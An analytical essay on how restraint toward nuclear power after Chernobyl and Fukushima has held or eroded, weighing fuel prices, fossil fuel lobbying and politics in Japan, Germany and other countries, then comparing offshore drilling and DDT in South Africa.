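Makarin and colleagues compared 34 countries that had built at least one nuclear plant. The 15 that were democracies in 1985 had each been adding an average of about one working reactor per year. After Chernobyl, that rate fell immediately to less than one every two years and later reached zero. In their simplest estimate, the average democracy added 0.7 fewer reactors per year after the accident, while the other countries showed no change. When they allowed for national income, growth slowed in both groups, though much more in the democracies.

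The most relevant result comes from an earlier abstract in the same line of research. Qian (2023), *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, reports that the slowdown in democracies was greater where fossil fuel reserves were large. The July 2024 draft no longer reports this result. It lists reserves among its data but doesn't use them to estimate the slowdown. The researchers don't explain the change. They may have dropped the result to make room for their new material on lobbying, or because it didn't hold up.

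Even if the result is right, it is weak evidence that countries with abundant fossil fuels held back longer. The abstract doesn't give the size of the effect. The comparison covers only about 15 democracies, so the United States, which had the most reactors and vast coal reserves, could account for much of the pattern by itself. The result is also about how sharply construction slowed, not how long countries held back.

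Chernobyl may also not have caused the slowdown at all. American utilities placed their last reactor order for a generation in 1978, the year before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and they cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year until 1973 but grew much more slowly afterwards, so utilities no longer needed all the plants they had planned. Most of the reactors that opened in the 1980s had been ordered during an earlier boom, so the number of working reactors would have levelled off at about the time of Chernobyl even without the accident.

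Makarin and colleagues count working reactors rather than orders, so they can't easily separate the effect of the 1970s collapse in orders from a reaction to Chernobyl in 1986. Qian attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies, which could reduce the number of working reactors sooner than cancelled orders would. But delays had other causes, including rising costs.

Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* treats the accident as just one factor in the decline. *Energy Realpolitik* (2008) blames long construction periods and large cost overruns, but considers a global glut of cheap oil and gas more important. If that is right, cheap substitutes slowed nuclear power mostly independently of any disaster. Much of the American slowdown would then not count as restraint, because a utility that turns down a reactor when a gas plant is cheaper is making an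 ordinary business decision.

However, cost and fear partly overlap as explanations, because frightened voters can make reactors more expensive. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*, a 2020 comparison of American states, is relevant to this overlap.

 

*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) reports that political conditions in a state correlated with the cost and construction time of nuclear plants, but not of coal plants. One would expect this pattern if opponents could raise the price of a reactor by delaying it. Makarin and colleagues write that regulators often introduce new requirements when a plant is already half built. The estimated cost of two reactors in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, and construction continued only after the federal government promised support. Makarin and colleagues estimate that recent Chinese reactors cost about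 $2 billion each.

This makes the claim harder to test. If fear makes reactors expensive, it also shrinks their cost advantage over gas plants, so a country that holds back from nuclear power will appear to have given up little. Using prices from before the accident avoids this problem.

### The fossil fuel lobby

Makarin and colleagues think that companies and unions with a stake in fossil fuels used the fear caused by Chernobyl to turn politicians against nuclear power, their competitor. They looked for evidence in American campaign donations and newspapers, and in British parliamentary speeches.

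For Congress, the researchers matched donations from 381 fossil fuel firms with 37,203 votes that individual members cast on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. Before Chernobyl, members who received more of this money were, if anything, less likely to vote against nuclear power, and more likely to be absent. Afterwards, members who received more were more likely to vote against it. The shift was concentrated in close votes and in bills the researchers considered important.

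Those bills could have had only a limited effect on construction. Of the roughly 110 in the study, seven concerned the construction, licensing or closure of plants, and 28 were about nuclear waste. The study's example of an anti-nuclear bill would have set up permanent stores for waste, which might have raised the industry's costs but would also have answered one of the main objections to building reactors. A member from a coal district might also have turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl without encouragement from donors, and attracted their money afterwards.

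Donations also rose. Compared with other firms, fossil fuel firms gave an estimated 40% more in the election cycle of the accident and 49% more over the following decade, though both estimates are only marginally significant. The increase came mostly from firms that started to donate. Among firms that donated in a given cycle, there was no clear rise in the amounts until after Fukushima. The 1986 collapse in oil prices may have given oil companies other reasons to seek political support in Washington.

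The newspaper evidence covers the six months before and after Chernobyl. Fossil fuel companies didn't buy more advertising after the accident, but papers that already depended more on their advertising increased their anti-nuclear coverage more. Papers with twice the share of fossil fuel advertising published roughly a fifth more anti-nuclear articles. Editors may have wanted to please advertisers, or readers in oil and coal regions may already have disliked nuclear power.

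The clearest evidence comes from Britain. Miners' unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament, and after Chernobyl these members made about one extra anti-nuclear speech every eight months, compared with an average of one every four years for all members. They didn't speak more about hospitals, health or clean water, and members sponsored by other unions didn't make more anti-nuclear speeches. A general concern for safety doesn't easily explain this pattern. But the speeches increased mainly from 1987, in the run-up to an election, and Parliament rarely voted on nuclear power, so there is no sign that the speeches changed any decision.

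Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) praises the research's data but finds the lobbying unsurprising, calling it "just how democracy works", and is more interested in the background on air pollution. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the nuclear slowdown led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, because countries burned more fossil fuels. They warn readers not to take the figure literally. It assumes that Chernobyl prevented 389 plants, which is far too many if orders had already collapsed.

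Still, coal is a good substitute for nuclear power only for people who don't count the deaths its pollution causes, and most voters can't trace a particular death to a power station.

Countries also kept using their old reactors, which made it fairly easy to go without new ones. Makarin and colleagues show that after Chernobyl, the average reactor in a democracy became almost four years older relative to reactors elsewhere. Relying on older reactors may also be less safe, since they have more accidents.

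### Cheap fuel or the people who sell it?

A country with large coal reserves tends to have both cheap coal and a coal industry that wants to sell it. Either could lead it to hold back from nuclear power longer. The finding that energy importers are less likely to stay out of nuclear power doesn't separate the two explanations, because importers usually lack both cheap coal and a coal industry. Qian's result on reserves wouldn't separate them either.

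With other technologies, restraint can last without anyone defending it if a cheap substitute is enough. But if the substitute's producers also have to lobby for restraint, a technology with a good substitute could still return quickly when those producers are few, poor or badly organised.

Countries that have only the fuel or only the lobby can help separate the explanations. A country that buys cheap gas through a pipeline has a substitute but few producers of its own, while a country with expensive, subsidised mines has a lobby but no cheap substitute. Britain in 1986 resembled the second kind. The National Coal Board wanted to close many pits it considered unproductive, and the miners had just lost a year-long strike. Margaret Thatcher's government favoured nuclear power partly because it would reduce the country's reliance on the miners.

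The miners' influence then collapsed. The coal industry employed 114,000 people at the end of 1985 and 49,000 in 1990. If the miners' lobbying had been the main obstacle, Britain should have started building reactors again. Instead it opened only one more, in 1995, and switched from coal to cheap gas from the North Sea. This suggests that having a substitute mattered more than the miners' lobbying. The evidence isn't decisive, because gas companies can lobby too and privatising the electricity industry exposed how expensive British reactors were.

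Price rises offer a sharper test of whether cheap substitutes or lobbying sustain restraint. Expensive fuel should weaken restraint that depends on cheap substitutes. But it also gives fuel producers more money to spend on politicians and more to lose from competition, so restraint sustained by lobbying should hold or even harden in countries that produce a lot of fuel. Kim and colleagues found that countries were less likely to stay out of nuclear power when oil was expensive. This tends to support the substitute explanation, though the finding has all the weaknesses of relying on a single world price.

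A better test would compare fuel producers with importers during the same price rise and check whether donations and lobbying increased before governments made their decisions. Recent events make this test possible. Fuel prices have jumped more than once since 2022, and *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again* (Isachenkov, 2026) reports that governments are turning back to reactors.

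## What happened to nuclear restraint when fossil fuels became expensive?

Following one country over time is a better test than comparing France with Italy, because fuel prices can double in months while a country's geography and institutions change slowly. Fuel prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and again after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026. If the claim is right, these increases should have weakened restraint, especially in countries that import their fuel.

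Many governments relaxed their nuclear laws and plans, but much less changed at the power plants. Two-thirds of the reactors that Japan has restarted since Fukushima were running again before Russia invaded Ukraine, and Germany closed its last three reactors after the invasion.

### Japan after Fukushima

Before the accident in March 2011, Japan's 54 reactors supplied about 30% of its electricity. *Japan's Energy Picture Fifteen Years Post-Fukushima* (Poneman and Gillispie, 2026) explains that the government had adopted an energy plan less than a year before the accident. The plan relied on nuclear power to reduce the risks of importing nearly all the country's oil, gas and coal, and it included no alternative. After the accident, the reactors shut down one after another as they came due for inspection, and by May 2012 none was running. Two restarted for about a year, but Japan otherwise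 had no nuclear electricity until 2015.

Japanese utilities brought back old oil and coal plants, and importers paid a premium for fuel bought at short notice. Even so, parts of the country had rolling blackouts. The economy ministry estimated the extra fuel cost at about ¥3.6 trillion in fiscal 2013, or roughly ¥28,000 per inhabitant, assuming that the reactors would otherwise have run as much as before the accident. By fiscal 2014, households were paying about 25% more for electricity than in fiscal 2010, and industry about 38% more. Along with the shutdown, a weaker yen contributed to these increases by making imports more expensive.

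Higher electricity prices may also have killed people. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) compares regions where prices rose by very different amounts, depending on how much each utility had relied on reactors. Where electricity became more expensive, people used less of it, and more of them died in very cold weather. The paper estimates at least 1,280 additional deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014. Poneman and Gillispie write that the Japanese government has linked one death to radiation from the accident, though the panicked evacuation may have caused others. The estimate of 1,280 depends on separating the effect of prices from that of the government's energy-saving campaigns, which may also have persuaded people to turn down their heating.

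Going without reactors cost Japan a great deal in the first few years, but restraint held. The first reactor to pass the new safety rules restarted in August 2015. By then the price of oil had more than halved in about a year, and the price of most of Japan's gas was tied to it. Japan began to return to nuclear power when going without it was getting cheaper. The safety review explains the timing better than fuel prices do. A new regulator had issued its standards in 2013 and took two years to review the first applications.

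The 2022 shock didn't speed up the restarts either. According to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026), from the website Nippon.com, 15 reactors had restarted by September 2026. Ten restarted in the six and a half years before the invasion of Ukraine, and five after it, in July and September 2023, October and December 2024, and January 2026. The pace fell from about three restarts every two years to roughly one a year. The reactors that were easier to restart probably went first, so expensive fuel may have kept the pace from falling further.

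Opinion moved more. The newspaper Asahi Shimbun has regularly asked people whether they favour restarting reactors:

| Poll | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | 27% | 61% |
| February 2022 | 38% | 47% |
| February 2023 | 51% | 42% |

The 2022 poll took place just before the invasion. Support rose by 11 points in the four years before that poll and by 13 points in the year after it. Fading memories could explain the slow rise, but hardly the sudden one. Expensive fuel is the obvious explanation for the sudden rise, but in March 2022 the government also issued its first warning of a power shortage in the Tokyo area, after an earthquake had knocked out several plants. People may have worried about blackouts as much as about their bills.

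Japan's policy changed after public opinion did. After Fukushima, the government had limited reactors to 40 years of operation in principle, and a 2023 law loosened that limit. In February 2025 the government dropped its aim of reducing dependence on nuclear power, and in July 2026 it announced that it would replace two to five reactors by the 2040s. It wants nuclear power to supply 20% of electricity by fiscal 2040, about double the current share. That would require most of the country's 33 remaining reactors, as The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026) points out.

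Japan's operable reactors produced 33.6% of what they could have in fiscal 2025, far below the peak of 84.2% in fiscal 1998, according to Japan Today's *Japan FY2025 nuclear output highest since 2011 crisis at 34% of capacity*. No other reactor is due to restart before April 2027, because none has both passed the safety review and won local consent. The next one, at Tomari in Hokkaido, will probably have to wait until the summer of 2027 or later for its seawall.

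Local consent matters because the people who live near a plant often don't get the benefits. Reactor 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, which restarted in January 2026 after almost 14 years, is in Niigata prefecture, but its electricity goes to Tokyo. *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2025* (2025) reports that the national government offered to pay for all the evacuation roads, and that the owner, TEPCO, which also ran the Fukushima plant, promised ¥100 billion for new businesses and jobs. Niigata, which would otherwise have captured little of the reactor's value, then agreed to the restart.

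The Japanese regions that lose the most from nuclear restraint have not been the fastest to abandon it. TEPCO's customers pay at least 10% more for electricity than customers of two utilities in western Japan that have restarted more reactors, and Hokkaido's utility plans to cut household bills by 11% once its Tomari plant is running. Yet only two of the 15 restarted reactors are in eastern Japan. Distance from Fukushima, reactor type and distrust of TEPCO have apparently mattered more than the size of electricity bills.

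Distrust can also return quickly. In January 2026 it emerged that Chubu Electric Power had falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant, and the regulator later announced that the company had tried to hide evidence. In September, a few months after the Iran war had pushed up fuel prices, the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors at the plant.

The Hamaoka case also bears on whether Japan's restarts count as erosion. The review exposed false data there, and in 2024 it rejected a reactor at Tsuruga because an active fault might run beneath it, so it is a real test. To the extent that restarted plants met standards that others failed, the shutdown ended because its condition was met. The looser age limit and the plan to build replacements are erosion, because neither was part of the terms for ending the shutdown.

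### Germany closed its reactors anyway

Germany is the hardest case for the claim that a technology's value and the lack of a substitute predict whether restraint lasts. In the year before its last three reactors closed in April 2023, Russian gas stopped arriving, electricity prices soared and the government brought coal plants back into service. The government still closed the reactors, even though giving up nuclear power had never been more expensive.

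Germany's nuclear exit policy was also older than the disaster. Gerhard Schröder's government agreed a gradual exit with the plant operators in June 2001, according to Money.pl's *Niemcy popełniły błąd* (2026). Angela Merkel's government later extended the reactors' lives, then reversed that decision after Fukushima. Mondo's opinion piece *Najluđi potez Angele Merkel* summarises a book that attributes the reversal to a state election 16 days after the accident, in which Merkel hoped to take an issue away from the Greens. Eight reactors closed in 2011, and the rest were to follow by the end of 2022. Before the accident, nuclear power had supplied about a quarter of Germany's electricity.

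*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that closing reactors after Fukushima cost society €3 to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Coal plants and net imports of electricity replaced most of the lost output. Demand, fuel prices and the supply of wind and solar power changed during the same period, so the researchers trained a machine learning model on hourly data from power plants to predict what each would have produced had the reactors stayed open. They conclude that policymakers would have thought the closures worthwhile only if they considerably overestimated the risk or cost of an accident.

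People still quote a figure of about $12 billion a year from an earlier version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019). Poneman and Gillispie's figure of around 1,100 German deaths a year also matches that version. The published range is better to use, and it is wide because the estimate depends heavily on the assumptions.

These figures help explain why Germans were comfortable with restraint for a decade. If more than half the cost comes from pollution deaths, the rest is less than €4 billion a year even at the top of the range, or under €50 per German. Voters rarely trace such deaths to a power station, so they could see only a small part of the cost.

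That explanation does not hold for 2022, when everybody could see the cost on their electricity bill. By the spring of 2023, most Germans no longer wanted the closure. In a YouGov poll cited by oEnergetice.cz's *German chancellor*, 33% wanted to keep the reactors indefinitely, 32% wanted to extend their lives for a limited time, and only 26% clearly supported ending nuclear power. Under the model in the second section, restraint should have ended then.

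Coalition politics explain much of why Germany didn't reverse its nuclear phase-out. The Greens, who grew out of the anti-nuclear movement, ran the economics ministry. Világgazdaság's *Ennyi volt, végül csak elismerték* (2026), which draws on the German publications Welt and Cicero, describes internal messages from 2022. On 6 March, ten days after Russia invaded Ukraine, a staff member wrote that the nuclear debate had to be closed by Tuesday. Ministry experts proposed looking into a limited extension, but their note reportedly never got from the office of the state secretary, Patrick Graichen, to the minister, Robert Habeck. The ministry argued that there wasn't enough fuel, but the supplier Westinghouse said nobody had asked it about faster delivery. The government kept the reactors running only a few months past the original deadline and relied on a state brake on electricity prices. Graichen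 has since acknowledged that keeping the reactors open would have given Germany more electricity at fairly low cost.

Welt and Cicero oppose the nuclear exit, and the leaked messages may be a selective sample. But the messages fit what the outcome already suggests. Closure was the legal default, so its opponents had to get a new law through a coalition that included the Greens, and its supporters only had to block that law.

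The claim's defenders can also point out that by 2023 the three remaining reactors supplied only about 5% of Germany's electricity, and that the more important decision came in 2011, when gas was easy to get. A government that still relied on reactors for a quarter of its electricity in 2022 might have acted differently. This argument is plausible, but it only partly defends the claim, because even 5% of the supply is valuable during a shortage, and the government was reopening coal plants to get more electricity.

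Different things have kept the decision in place since the closure. Chancellor Merz complained in January 2026 that Germany had "the most expensive energy transition in the entire world" (Brussels Signal, 2026), but he considers the exit irreversible. A group of former plant managers disagrees in World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). They think recently closed reactors could run again, and cite a report, written with the pro-nuclear group Nuklearia, that lists up to 14 as recoverable. But they also say that operators have no interest in restarting the plants under current rules, and that nuclear law keeps other investors out. Demolition makes a restart more expensive every month, and they want the government to suspend it.

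Irreversibility can't explain why Germany's reactors closed, because they were still running, with trained staff, on the day they were shut down. It can explain why a chancellor who thinks the closure was a mistake hasn't undone it. Germany's reasons for adopting restraint, carrying it out, and now keeping it have all been different, and none was that coal and gas were cheap.

### Seven other countries

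Germany might be unusual, so the table shows what other countries with nuclear bans or closure plans have done. It separates changes in the rules from what has happened to reactors.

| Country | Restraint adopted | Shock or scare | Change in the rules | Reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 2003 law to close all reactors by 2025 | Gas prices, 2022 | Government backed a ten-year extension for two reactors in March 2022; parliament repealed the law in 2025 | Two may run until 2035; five closed between 2022 and 2025 |
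| Sweden | 1980 referendum, followed by a plan to close all by 2010 | Electricity prices, 2022 | Parliament allowed replacements in 2010 and lifted the limit of ten reactors from 2024 | Six remain; no new one has opened |
| Switzerland | 2017 referendum, banning new reactors from 2018 | Fear of winter shortages, 2022 | Government proposed lifting the ban in August 2025 | Existing ones may run as long as they are safe |
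| Italy | 1987 and 2011 referendums | Gas prices, 2022 | Government approved a bill in 2025 to prepare a return | None |
| Taiwan | Government policy since 2016 of having no reactors by 2025 | Import costs, 2022 | Parliament allowed 20-year extensions in May 2025 | The last one closed four days later |
| Spain | 2019 timetable to close all by 2035 | Gas prices, 2022; national blackout, April 2025 | Owners asked in October 2025 to run the Almaraz plant until 2030 | All seven were in service at the end of 2025 |
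| Denmark | 1985 decision by parliament to exclude nuclear power | Gas prices, 2022 | Government announced a study of new reactor types in May 2025 | It has never had a nuclear power plant |

After 2022, someone influential in each country moved towards nuclear power, but by the end of 2025 only Belgium had kept reactors running past a closing date because of the rise in fossil fuel prices. Laws and proposals alone therefore make restraint look weaker than it was. Even in Belgium, two more reactors closed in the months after parliament repealed the phase-out law. Taiwan's parliament voted to allow licence extensions in the same week that its last reactor's licence expired. In an August 2025 referendum, most voters supported restarting that plant, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

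Belgium fits the claim best. Within a month of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, its government, which included Green parties, chose to extend the lives of two reactors. The reactors already existed, so the extension offered a lot of electricity for little new investment. Italy and Denmark would have to build reactors, so a change of policy can't lower bills there for at least a decade. A fuel shock therefore gives their governments much less reason to pay for new reactors than to announce a change of policy.

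Sweden is a poor example of expensive fuel ending nuclear restraint, though people often cite it. Most of the weakening of its nuclear phase-out happened while fuel was affordable, long before the war in Ukraine. Ten reactors were still running when the 2010 deadline for closing them arrived, and parliament had already voted to allow replacements.

### The Iran war

Many of these governments were already changing course when the second price shock came. At a summit in Paris on 10 March 2026, as the prices of imported oil and gas surged, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called the decline of nuclear power in Europe a "strategic mistake", according to Reuters' *Reducing Europe's nuclear energy sector was 'strategic mistake', EU chief says* (2026). Nuclear power's share of European electricity had fallen from about a third in 1990 to 15%. At the summit, four more countries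 joined a pledge to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050, bringing the number of signatories to 38.

Merz answered within about a day that Germany's nuclear exit was irreversible, according to DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026) and Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany's nuclear phaseout 'irreversible' but experts disagree* (2026). The far-right Alternative for Germany proposed restarting reactors the same month, and veterans of the anti-nuclear movement opposed this, according to *歐洲能源變局* (2026), a report by Taiwan's news agency CNA. By November the think tank R21 was calling for a larger role for nuclear power, Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026) reported. Hospodářské noviny's *Vrací se Němci k jádru?* describes some rethinking in German politics, including a plan for the state to buy a stake in a nuclear company, but still considers new German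 reactors very unlikely.

It is too early to know how the war will affect restraint. Speeches and pledges would be expected in the first months even if no reactors were ever built. Japan's plan to replace old reactors came four months after the Paris summit, but its policy of making maximum use of nuclear power was already a year old when the war began. If fuel prices fall again and the new plans survive, that will suggest the price spike mattered less than the direction governments had already taken.

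### Data centres and American reactors

Growing demand for electricity, like expensive fuel, can make it more expensive to go without nuclear power. Data centres for AI need a great deal of electricity at all hours, and Japan's government cited their growth as a reason to use the country's reactors more. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from the Three Mile Island plant. Google and Amazon have announced large investments in new types of reactor.

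Microsoft's electricity is to come from the undamaged reactor next to the one that partly melted down in 1979. The undamaged reactor went back into service in 1985 and closed in 2019 because it couldn't compete with cheap gas. Owners also set out to reopen Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa, which had closed in 2022 and 2020, mainly for commercial reasons. Since none of these plants closed out of restraint, reopening them doesn't show that restraint has weakened. It does show that an urgent buyer can make nuclear power more competitive with gas. A technology company that would otherwise wait years for a grid connection or a new power station may pay well above the usual price for electricity from a reactor that only needs repairs.

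Faster licensing is a better candidate for weakened restraint, because safety reviews limit how companies may use the technology. According to Poneman and Gillispie, the Trump administration hopes to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050 through four executive orders. In one of them, from May 2025, it told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider how it sets radiation limits.

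*Fission for Algorithms* (2025), by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that officials and companies are using a supposed AI race to justify weaker nuclear safety rules. It says a regulator working to a fixed deadline will find it harder to insist on evidence that an unfamiliar design is safe. It also warns against using generative AI to write licensing documents, since a hurried reviewer could miss a plausible mistake in a safety case. Supporters of faster licensing answer that years of review add cost without adding much safety. Both sides could be right about different rules. A deadline does no harm if it only removes duplicated paperwork, but it might if it cuts short the testing of a new cooling system.

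If AI Now is right, demand for electricity can weaken restraint by loosening the rules that plants operate under, which a count of reactors wouldn't show. Looser rules would also make another accident more likely, and with it a new round of restraint.

### Was it the price?

Fuel prices rose while several other changes were also pushing governments towards nuclear power. The order of events helps a little to separate their effects.

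European gas prices peaked in August 2022 and had fallen a long way by the middle of 2023. Belgium decided to extend two reactors during the spike. But Sweden lifted its limit on reactors in 2024, and Belgium's repeal, the Swiss proposal, the Danish study and Japan's new energy plan all came in 2025. Some delay is natural because legislation takes time, but if price were the whole explanation, support for nuclear power should have weakened as fuel became cheaper.

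Worry about security of supply fits the delay better. A government that has seen a supplier cut off its gas may want reactors even when gas is cheap again, in case it happens again. This is close to the claim about substitutes, because a fuel that a hostile state can withhold is a worse substitute than an equally priced fuel with a secure supply. But a researcher who measured the cost of abstaining only by current prices would have expected much of the restraint to return in 2023.

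Climate policy works in a similar way, because once a government has promised to stop burning coal and gas, they are no longer long-term replacements for reactors, whatever they cost. In 2023, Sweden changed its goal from fully renewable electricity to fully fossil-free electricity, which made room for nuclear power without any change in the price of fuel. But climate policy had existed for decades by then, and Germany's Greens supported both strict climate targets and the nuclear exit, so climate policy alone does not seem to be enough to end nuclear restraint.

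Changes of government often came just before changes in the law. Sweden's right-wing parties took office in October 2022, a new Belgian coalition repealed the phase-out within months of taking power in 2025, and Taiwan's parliament voted for extensions after the governing party had lost its majority there. Voters may have chosen these parties partly because of high energy bills. If so, prices affected the law by helping to change the government, and the two explanations don't compete. But a new government did not always reverse the policy. In Germany, the party of the chancellor who took office in 2025 had called the closure a mistake, yet no reactor was restarted.

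By 2022 the Fukushima disaster was more than a decade old, which may have made all the other pressures more effective. The same price rise might have had little effect in 2012. Japan's fuel bill was enormous between 2011 and 2014, yet most people still opposed restarting reactors years later. When fuel became expensive again in 2022, opinion shifted in favour of restarts within a year. This roughly fits the illustrative model, in which fear falls slowly until a sudden rise in cost outweighs it.

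Countries that export fuel offer a further check, since expensive gas makes them richer. Australia exports coal and gas and has banned nuclear power since the late 1990s. In 2025 its voters rejected an opposition that had promised to build reactors, and the ban survived. This fits the claim, although Australians had many other reasons to vote as they did. Norway fits less well, because its government appointed a committee in 2024 to examine whether the country should have nuclear power, even though it has plenty of hydropower and its gas income had soared in 2022.

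## Does the pattern hold for other civilian technologies?

Coal and gas replace nuclear power unusually well because they produce the same electricity. If the losses from giving up a technology determine how long restraint lasts, restraint should end sooner where substitutes are worse. Offshore oil drilling and the insecticide DDT are the usual examples, since governments restricted both and relented when the losses from going without them grew large. Solar geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers may have enormous benefits, yet restraint has lasted there, which seems to count against the claim, though all four cases are more complicated than the usual accounts suggest.

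### Offshore drilling

In January 1969, an oil well off the coast of Santa Barbara, California, blew out and spilled roughly 80,000 to 100,000 barrels. California stopped issuing new leases in its own waters, which extend three miles from shore, but the federal government, which controls the waters beyond, kept selling leases off California in the 1970s. Congress did not restrict new leasing until 1981, after the Reagan administration had proposed opening much more of the coast. *End of an Era*, by the environmental campaign group NRDC, describes how Congress renewed the ban every year until 2008. The memory of Santa Barbara contributed to the ban, but Congress imposed it 12 years after the spill, when oil was close to a record price.

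Petrol prices then rose above $4 a gallon in the summer of 2008. The table shows prices alongside polls from Gallup (*Majority of Americans Support Drilling in Off-Limits Areas*), the Pew Research Center, CNN (reported in ENN's *Most Americans Now Support Offshore Oil Drilling*) and Rasmussen (cited by the Institute for Energy Research, a think tank that favours drilling).

| Date | Petrol, $ per gallon | In favour of more drilling | What happened |
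|---|---|---|---|
| May 2008 | 3.80 | 57% (Gallup) | |
| July 2008 | 4.10 | 69% (CNN) | President Bush lifted a separate presidential ban |
| September 2008 | 3.70 | | Congress let its ban lapse |
| Late 2008 | about 2 | more than 2 to 1 (Rasmussen) | |
| February 2010 | 2.60 | 63% (Pew) | |
| June 2010 | 2.70 | 44% (Pew) | Deepwater Horizon was still leaking |
| March 2011 | 3.60 | 57% (Pew) | |

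Scientific American's *House votes to let offshore drilling ban expire* reports that Democrats gave up their long-standing support for the ban after soaring fuel prices became a top campaign issue. The House passed a spending bill without the ban, 370 to 58. More than 600 million acres of coastal waters opened to leasing on 1 October 2008, according to Grist's *Requiem for a moratorium*.

The timing fits the claim, but the polls don't prove that the price changed people's minds. Gallup's question was new and included wilderness areas, so the rise from 57% to 69% isn't a trend. Support was still high after the price of petrol had halved. Only 51% of people in the CNN poll expected drilling to make petrol cheaper the following year, and that expectation was optimistic, since a new offshore field usually takes most of a decade to produce oil.

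The ban was also easy to end. It lapsed unless Congress renewed it every year, and Bush threatened to veto any spending bill that renewed it. In Germany, by contrast, the legal default had favoured restraint. NRDC, which was campaigning against the oil companies at the time, says they spent hundreds of millions of dollars on publicity and lobbying.

Restraint in practice also outlasted the law. Federal officials have not sold a lease off California since the 1980s (Taxin, 2026, *Trump administration ratchets up its fight to get more oil flowing*). Measured by lease sales there, the restraint has lasted more than 40 years, although someone who looked only at the law would conclude that expensive petrol ended it after 27.

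The Deepwater Horizon spill in the Gulf of Mexico was far larger than the Santa Barbara spill but led to a much shorter pause. The rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers, and the government estimated that about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. At the end of May, the government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. It lifted the halt on 12 October, seven weeks early, even though petrol cost only about $2.80 a gallon.

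The difference arose because the coastal ban prevented companies from buying leases they had never owned, while the 2010 halt stopped work on 33 wells, and rig crews and suppliers in Louisiana were losing income within weeks. That supports the claim if the cost of not drilling includes lost wages and idle equipment as well as the price of fuel. But companies could resume only if they certified that they met new safety rules, and the first permit for the kind of well covered by the halt came in February 2011. To the extent that resuming depended on meeting those rules, the halt ended without the restraint having weakened.

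A later reversal is a better example of restraint eroding. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the government split its offshore regulator so that the people who sold leases would no longer police safety. gCaptain's *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* describes the plan to reunite the two halves. They have since merged into the Marine Minerals Administration, after about 15 years apart.

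### The current leasing plan

In November 2025 the Trump administration proposed 34 new offshore lease sales, including the first off California since 1984, according to S&P Global's *Trump administration proposes expanded US offshore oil and gas leasing regime* (2025). The previous plan had three, all in the Gulf. The new plan leaves out the Atlantic, Washington and Oregon, according to *11th National Oil and Gas Leasing Program Development* by BOEM, the agency that then ran the sales. The plan has to pass through a draft, a proposed programme, a proposed final programme and approval by the interior secretary (Federal Register, 2025). It has reached the second stage, the proposed programme. The campaign group Oceana objects in *Protect Our Coasts* that this version still includes all of California and parts of Florida's Gulf coast. BOEM has tentatively set the first sale off Southern California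 for 2027.

Oil was fairly cheap when the administration published this plan. The Iran war drove prices to four-year highs only afterwards, so expensive fuel can't explain why the government wanted to open California's coast. The oil companies' response fits even less well with the idea that high prices make this restraint unbearable. MarineLink's *81m Acres Opened in Gulf of America Lease Sale* (2026) reports that an August 2026 auction, the second since the war began, drew bids on 0.4% of the acreage on offer. High bids totaled $279.4 million in December 2025, before the war, but fell to $47 million in March. They recovered only to $82.7 million in August, according to National Law Review's *Federal Lease Sales Are Now on a Schedule*. Groom notes in *Alaska's Cook Inlet Set for Fresh Offshore Lease Sale* that a March sale in the inlet attracted no bids.

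Shale oil is probably the reason. In May 2026 companies paid more than $4 billion for 33,530 acres of federal land in Texas and New Mexico, or about $120,000 an acre. In the August auction they offered about $250 an acre for the Gulf. Some of that gap exists because companies know the Texan rock better and must spend more to drill in deep water, but those are also reasons why shale is a good substitute for offshore oil.

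If the claim is right, a substitute this good should help restraint on offshore drilling last, yet the government is trying to end that restraint. The claim could still hold if politicians respond to what they think a technology is worth, or to donors and voters who like drilling, but then fuel prices are a poor predictor of what governments will do. If companies also ignore the Californian auctions, the coast may stay free of new rigs because drilling there is unprofitable, which wouldn't count as restraint.

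### DDT in South Africa

DDT tests the claim about substitutes, but not what happens to fear after a disaster, because DDT had no equivalent of Chernobyl. Governments restricted it because of gradual damage to birds and other wildlife and worries about residues in food and breast milk.

South Africa had sprayed DDT on the inside walls of houses since the 1940s to kill the mosquitoes that spread malaria. Decades of spraying had wiped out one of the main malaria mosquitoes, *Anopheles funestus*, in the country. In 1996 South Africa switched to pyrethroids, newer insecticides that break down faster and don't stain walls. But *An. funestus* had become resistant to pyrethroids, and by 1999 it was back in KwaZulu-Natal, in houses that workers had sprayed with them.

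| Year | Reported malaria cases (rounded) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 8,800 | |
| 1996 | 27,000 | Switch from DDT to pyrethroids |
| 1997 | 23,000 | |
| 1998 | 26,000 | |
| 1999 | 51,000 | Resistant mosquitoes found |
| 2000 | 64,600 | DDT spraying resumed |
| 2001 | 26,500 | New malaria drug in KwaZulu-Natal |
| 2002 | 15,600 | |

The restraint lasted about four years and ended within months of the discovery that the substitute had failed. Of the four cases, this is the clearest match between a lost substitute and a reversal.

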